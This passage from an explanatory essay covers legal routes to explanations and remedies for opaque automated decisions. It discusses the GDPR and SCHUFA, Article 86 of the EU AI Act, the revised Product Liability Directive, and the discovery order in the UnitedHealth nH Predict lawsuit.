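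The officer's signature matters because a decision that she really makes is not "solely" automated. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in the earlier *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. The decision may therefore still fall under Article 22 if the officer nearly always follows the score. If the bank gave her time and real authority to disagree, her review would be more worthwhile, but the roofer could lose his clearest claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

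Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. Someone who is significantly affected by such a decision and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Neither right requires the bank to explain anything to the officer. But if the bank must be able to give the roofer a true account when he asks, it could show the officer the same account before she signs. She would then know why she was refusing him, and might send the file back while he could still get the loan.

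### Claims against the manufacturer

The revised Product Liability Directive deals with opacity after someone has suffered harm. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof that they were careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

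Suppose a hospital buys new software in 2027 that fails to mark a tumour, and the radiologist misses it too. The patient sues the manufacturer. She has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the evidence is in the manufacturer's hands. Two parts of the directive help her:

- Article 9 allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if she has shown that her claim is plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
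- Article 10 requires the court to presume that the software was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for her even after disclosure, provided that she shows they are likely.

Without these presumptions, a patient would usually lose when nobody can explain the system, because she has the burden of proof. The manufacturer can rebut the presumptions, but it risks losing the case if it cannot account for its own software. It therefore has a financial reason to keep good records and to build software that somebody can examine.

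The directive could also relieve some of the pressure on the radiologist. Under it, a manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so the company cannot avoid paying by arguing that a doctor should have noticed the tumour. The radiologist's own negligence remains a matter for national law.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination as such, so it would not help the roofer even if losing the loan ruined his business. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The roofer would have to rely on data protection, consumer or anti-discrimination law.

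### What a court could learn about UnitedHealth

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict shows how late this kind of information can arrive. Families of two deceased patients filed the case in 2023, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The remaining claims concern the company's promise, in its insurance documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs allege that the company used AI instead. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

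The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, dealt with what the company had to disclose and did not decide who was right. UnitedHealth had argued that much of the material was irrelevant or too burdensome to collect. Besides policies, training materials and the review board's records, the magistrate judge ordered it to produce:

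- documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' judgement;
- projected savings on care after a hospital stay;
- performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended how much of this care patients should get.

Besides the source code, the judge let the company withhold the data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. She did so because they did not seem relevant to a breach-of-contract claim, not because they were secret. As a result, the plaintiffs may learn what the tool was for without learning whether its data represented patients like them. But little of the opacity came from the mathematics, since most of what the court ordered the company to disclose was information it already had and could have explained in plain language.

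The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict. That increase would have been a good reason to investigate years earlier, although it does not prove that the tool caused it or that the denials were wrong. Cofone argues that organisations should ask for such figures when they buy a system and at every later review.

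Even a successful request for documents takes time. The judge gave the company 21 days, and a later *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) extended the deadline. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked permission to add a new defence (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). Disclosure will come too late to help the patients who have died or the staff who had to act on the tool's predictions.

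The records about pay and discipline may still help those staff. If managers did punish people for departing from nH Predict's estimates, the records could show that a care coordinator had far less choice than her job title suggests. Similarly, if the roofer's lawyer asked why the loan officer signed, the bank's bonus rules and her daily quota of files might explain it better than the source code could.
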